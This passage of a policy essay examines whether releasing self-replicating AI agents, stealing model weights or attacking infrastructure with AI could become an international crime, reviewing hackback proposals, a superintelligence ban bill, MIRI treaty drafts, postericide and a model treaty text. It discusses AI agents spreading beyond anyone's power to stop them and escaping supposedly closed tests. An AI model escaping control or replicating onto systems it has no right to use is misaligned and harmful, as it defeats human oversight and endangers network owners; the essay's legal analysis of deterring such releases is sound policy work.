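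The programme is supposed to avoid state hackers, but the memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Many Russian and Chinese hackers work partly for the state and partly for themselves, so American companies could end up attacking another government's contractors. CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding attacks on groups associated with a state, which is broader than its wording.

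### An exception for one's own hackers

Letters of marque would also legitimise conduct that an international offence would forbid. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, the security writer Schneier (2026) objects that countries no longer issue them at sea and should not start issuing them in cyberspace. The Paris Declaration does not settle whether countries may do so, since it concerns war at sea and the United States never joined it.

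If an American company with a government contract breaks into a ransomware gang's server in state C without C's permission, its engineers have probably committed a crime under C's law. The contract does not change that. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, said at the IST discussion that the government cannot protect companies from foreign criminal law, so they are "buying a lot of risk without much protection".

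If states then agreed that any of them could try people who hack infrastructure, and the operation accidentally shut down a power station, the engineers could face arrest wherever they travelled. The United States would probably ask for an exception for hackers acting under government authority, and China and Russia could ask for the same. The offence would then cover only hackers without that authority, much as piracy law exempted licensed privateers before 1856.

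Supporters might reply that a treaty could permit disabling a criminal's server while punishing an attack on a power station. That would work only if governments trusted one another to decide who is a criminal, which is difficult when one of the bills counts foreign governments as criminal enterprises. A treaty could avoid much of this dispute by allowing a server to be disabled only with the consent of the state where it is located.

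## Proposals for an international AI offence

Nobody appears to have formally proposed making it an international crime to steal model weights, release a self-replicating agent or attack infrastructure with AI. The existing proposals mostly concern building AI too capable for people to control, and none includes universal jurisdiction.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), anyone who broke or tried to break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Common Dreams reports that Casar said this matched the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A company could lose the right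 to do business.

The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), called the bill "forthcoming legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text and that the bill's support in Congress was unclear.

The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On a plain reading, the "broad range" wording might already cover some models on sale in 2026. A foreign court would struggle to decide which systems the offence covered, so the definition would need much more detail before other states could adopt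 it.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. The summary contains no claim that American courts could try foreigners for what they build abroad.

### Draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has written the most detailed treaty drafts. One, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Four MIRI researchers published a revised version that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

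Both versions would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a limit some models already exceeded in 2025. Owners of more than about 16 top-end AI chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The drafts would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Article IX of both versions requires each party to penalise people who do forbidden research. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and parties must change their laws if necessary. The article does not require criminal penalties, so a state could apparently comply with heavy fines. The commentary on the website suggests a harsher model, the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

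A footnote goes further, suggesting that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". This comes closest to universal jurisdiction, because any state may already try crimes against humanity. But the footnote only suggests exploring the idea and does not mention jurisdiction. It would also be a large extension, since a researcher training a model has not attacked anyone.

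To stop developers in other countries, the drafts rely on pressuring governments and targeting hardware instead of on trials. MIRI's *Summary* says that parties need not enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. In the website version, those measures start with sanctions and can end with sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips or military strikes. An international offence of attacking infrastructure with AI might cover some of that sabotage, so its drafters would again face demands to exempt governments' own hackers.

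Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote an earlier draft centred on a worldwide limit on computing power (Miotti, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). He called for a treaty again in June 2026 (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*).

### A crime of endangering humanity

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a broader crime, postericide, in *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017). She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". A person can be guilty even if nobody dies. She compares it to drunk driving, which is a crime even when the driver gets home safely, because driving drunk is dangerous. She expects that only large organisations such as states and multinational companies could commit postericide, though courts would try the individuals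 responsible.

She mentions AI only in passing, and her main examples concern the climate. One is a company that cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then collapses and stops spraying, which makes temperatures soar. She argues that such conduct belongs in international criminal law because it destroys the security people need to enjoy any of their rights.

The comparison with drunk driving works less well for AI. Legislators can set an alcohol limit because they have statistics on crashes, but there are none on how often a given kind of AI training leads towards extinction. McKinnon also relies on a rule from the philosopher Henry Shue, who says we may ignore exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, prevention is affordable, and we understand how the loss would come about. But she places AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or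 reliable theory. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove something that experts still dispute.

Even if that problem were solved, postericide would cover few of the acts considered here. Stealing a model, causing a three-day blackout or building a network of infected television boxes does not threaten human survival.

McKinnon discusses trials under universal jurisdiction as part of the theory of international criminal law, but she does not say which courts should try postericide. A related paper, *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, proposes a special convention against "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. Omnicide is narrower than postericide because it excludes recklessness, so it would not apply to a developer who took a terrible risk hoping that all would go well.

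In September 2026 Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton published *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026). Its summary calls for "urgent international legal efforts" to regulate AI and does not mention a new crime.

### Four routes to an offence

Governments could create an international AI offence by adding a protocol to a cybercrime convention, writing a separate treaty, amending the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), or passing matching national laws in the hope that customary international law follows.

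| Route | What it needs | Threshold | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to a cybercrime convention | Agreement among states that have joined the convention | UN: at least 60 parties before they can consider a protocol, then consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of those voting. Budapest: five ratifications for each protocol so far | Second Budapest protocol: talks began in 2017, and it was still one ratification short in June 2026 |
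| Separate prosecute-or-extradite treaty | A new text and willing states | Negotiators choose: ten ratifications for hijacking, 22 for bombings | Hijacking: three years from first request to entry into force. Nuclear terrorism: ten years |
| Amendment to the ICC statute | Support from most ICC members | Consensus or two-thirds of all members to adopt. A new crime then binds only members that accept it | Aggression: on the court's list in 1998, defined in 2010, open to prosecution in 2018 |
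| Matching national laws | Similar statutes, and other governments' acceptance of the jurisdiction they claim | No vote and no fixed number of states | Genocide: banned by treaty in 1948, but US law reached foreigners with no American link only in 2007 |

One advantage of a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention is that the General Assembly has already arranged talks. When it adopted the convention in December 2024, it asked the committee that had negotiated it to work on a protocol that could add new offences, with a first session two years later. But in July 2026 the convention was still far from entering into force, and even further from the 60 parties that a protocol requires. The talks could also reopen the dispute over online speech.

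Governments can negotiate a separate treaty quickly when they face an emergency and agree on the crime. They negotiated the bombings convention in about a year. No government wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, but the nuclear terrorism convention still took eight years to negotiate, partly because states disagreed about whether it should cover their own armed forces. States could also begin with a framework convention, which *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes as a treaty with loosely specified duties that later protocols fill in. This would make the first agreement easier to reach but postpone the hardest part, defining the crime.

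An ICC amendment would do little against the most likely defendants, because the United States, China and Russia are not members. If a member rejected the amendment, the court could not try the new crime when it was committed by that member's nationals or on its territory. An amendment would not by itself give national courts any new right to hold trials.

Countries could start passing matching national laws now, and would need them under any of the treaties. It is harder to predict whether those laws would become customary international law. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice said that a customary rule can form quickly if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests are "specially affected". For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China.

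The separate treaty seems the best of the four proposals. It can contain a stronger duty to prosecute than the cybercrime conventions do and can enter into force with few members. States could pass the national laws while they negotiate it.

### A model offence

The text below is an illustration, not a government proposal. It builds on the earlier draft about self-replicating agents and leaves the disputed definition of such agents to a separate article.

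> 1. A person commits an offence by deliberately starting a self-replicating agent knowing that its copies are likely to spread to computers the person has no right to use, or beyond the person's power to stop them.
> 2. Paragraph 1 does not cover research on computers whose owners have agreed to it, if a public authority has approved the safeguards in advance and the researchers follow them.
> 3. Each party must give its courts jurisdiction if the person acts on its territory, if the person is its national, if a copy runs on a computer in its territory, or if a suspect is present there and it does not extradite them.
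> 4. A party whose only link is the suspect's presence must notify the parties with another link. If one of them requests extradition within 60 days and intends a genuine trial, that request takes priority, unless the suspect would face persecution.
> 5. A party that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite them must send the case to its prosecutors, whatever its reason and whether or not another party has requested extradition.
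> 6. Before disabling a copy, a party must save it together with the related logs and payment records, unless the delay would allow serious harm. It must keep this evidence for a year and share it with other parties on request.

Paragraph 1 requires knowledge, as the earlier draft did, so a company would not be guilty if its agent escaped from what the company believed was a closed test, however negligent the company had been. Prosecutors would not have to prove any damage.

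A sealed experiment would usually be lawful even without paragraph 2, but the exception lets researchers know before they begin that their work is lawful. This matters most when they are testing whether the seal holds. However, a government might use research permits to approve whatever its own hackers do. Requiring the consent of every computer's owner limits that risk, since no permit could then authorise an agent to spread across foreign networks.

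Suppose a citizen of state A starts an agent in B, its copies spread to C and D, and police in F arrest him at an airport. Under paragraph 3, A, B, C and D all have a link to the offence, while F has jurisdiction only because he is there. Paragraph 4 requires F to offer the case to those four states, where the evidence and victims probably are. This rule also reduces the scope for politically motivated trials. If none of them asks for him, or only A does and it plainly intends to shield him, F must prosecute him under paragraph 5. If he gets home before he is arrested, paragraph 5 also binds A, although a government determined to protect him could still hold a sham investigation.

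Paragraph 4 gives neither C nor D priority if both ask for him, so F would have to choose. That could annoy one of them but would at least prevent a stalemate.

Paragraph 6 deals with a conflict between police and network operators. An operator wants to delete an infection immediately, but the deleted copy may hold the only clues to who started it. The exception for serious harm lets a hospital clean its machines first.

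The draft's duty to prosecute or extradite applies only among its parties, whereas universal jurisdiction is open to every state. If A had not joined, Cassese's objection would apply to a trial in F, though C and D could still claim jurisdiction over the harm in their own territory. The draft also leaves official immunity unchanged. Governments would probably ask for an exemption for their armed forces, like the one in the bombings convention, which would exclude some of the most capable offenders.

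### Would the United States and China accept it?

Most of the leading AI companies, and much of the evidence a court would need, are in the United States or China. If either country stayed out of a treaty, suspects could take refuge there. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the two could bring in nearly every other state, but they concede that there is no political will for the agreement they propose, which is far more demanding than such a treaty.

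The talks of autumn 2026 support the sceptics about global rules. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They took much the same positions in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

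Trump and Xi did agree on smaller things. The main result of their September meeting was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel, and they also settled on the term "super intelligence" for the technology (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

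None of these agreements concerns crime or extradition. But Trump objected to rules that might hold AI back, and an offence of knowingly releasing a replicator would not restrict any company's ordinary products. Both countries have also joined the hijacking and bombings conventions, so each has accepted a duty to prosecute or extradite offenders it had no wish to protect. Neither would want to protect a hobbyist who releases an agent that neither government controls, but a government would want to protect an engineer who brings home a rival's model weights.

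A protocol to the Budapest Convention would leave out China, and one to the UN convention would probably leave out the United States. States could start a separate treaty without either country, but it would reach only suspects who travel to a participating state.

### Offenders nobody can identify

The threat of prison does little to deter people who expect never to be caught. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and hackers are hard to catch. Someone who starts a replicator could be even harder to catch, because it needs no central server that investigators could trace back to them.

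A new offence might even make people more secretive. McKinnon admits that a law against postericide could increase the danger by leading the people responsible to hide what they are doing. Someone who regretted releasing an agent might delete the evidence instead of warning anyone. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring lighter sentences for people who report a release quickly and help to stop it.

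The objection is weaker for people with a reputation and a career to lose. Companies, university researchers and server providers can be found, and most would obey a clear law without prosecutions. In its commentary, MIRI makes the same point about AI researchers, most of whom "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Some anonymous offenders can be found too, as the people who wrote the Morris worm and the Love Bug were.

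An offence also has uses besides deterrence. It can give police grounds to search a suspect's home before the agent has spread, and it lets one state ask another for evidence. These powers help identify offenders, so the objection is weaker against a treaty with a duty to preserve evidence than against universal jurisdiction alone.

Victims may need help even if no one is convicted. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of civil liability for cross-border AI harms, examines insurance and shared compensation funds, such as those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Insurance can pay victims before anyone establishes who was at fault. But someone who releases an AI system anonymously has no insurer, so governments or AI companies would have to finance a fund. Tran expects rivalry between states to obstruct binding rules on liability as well.
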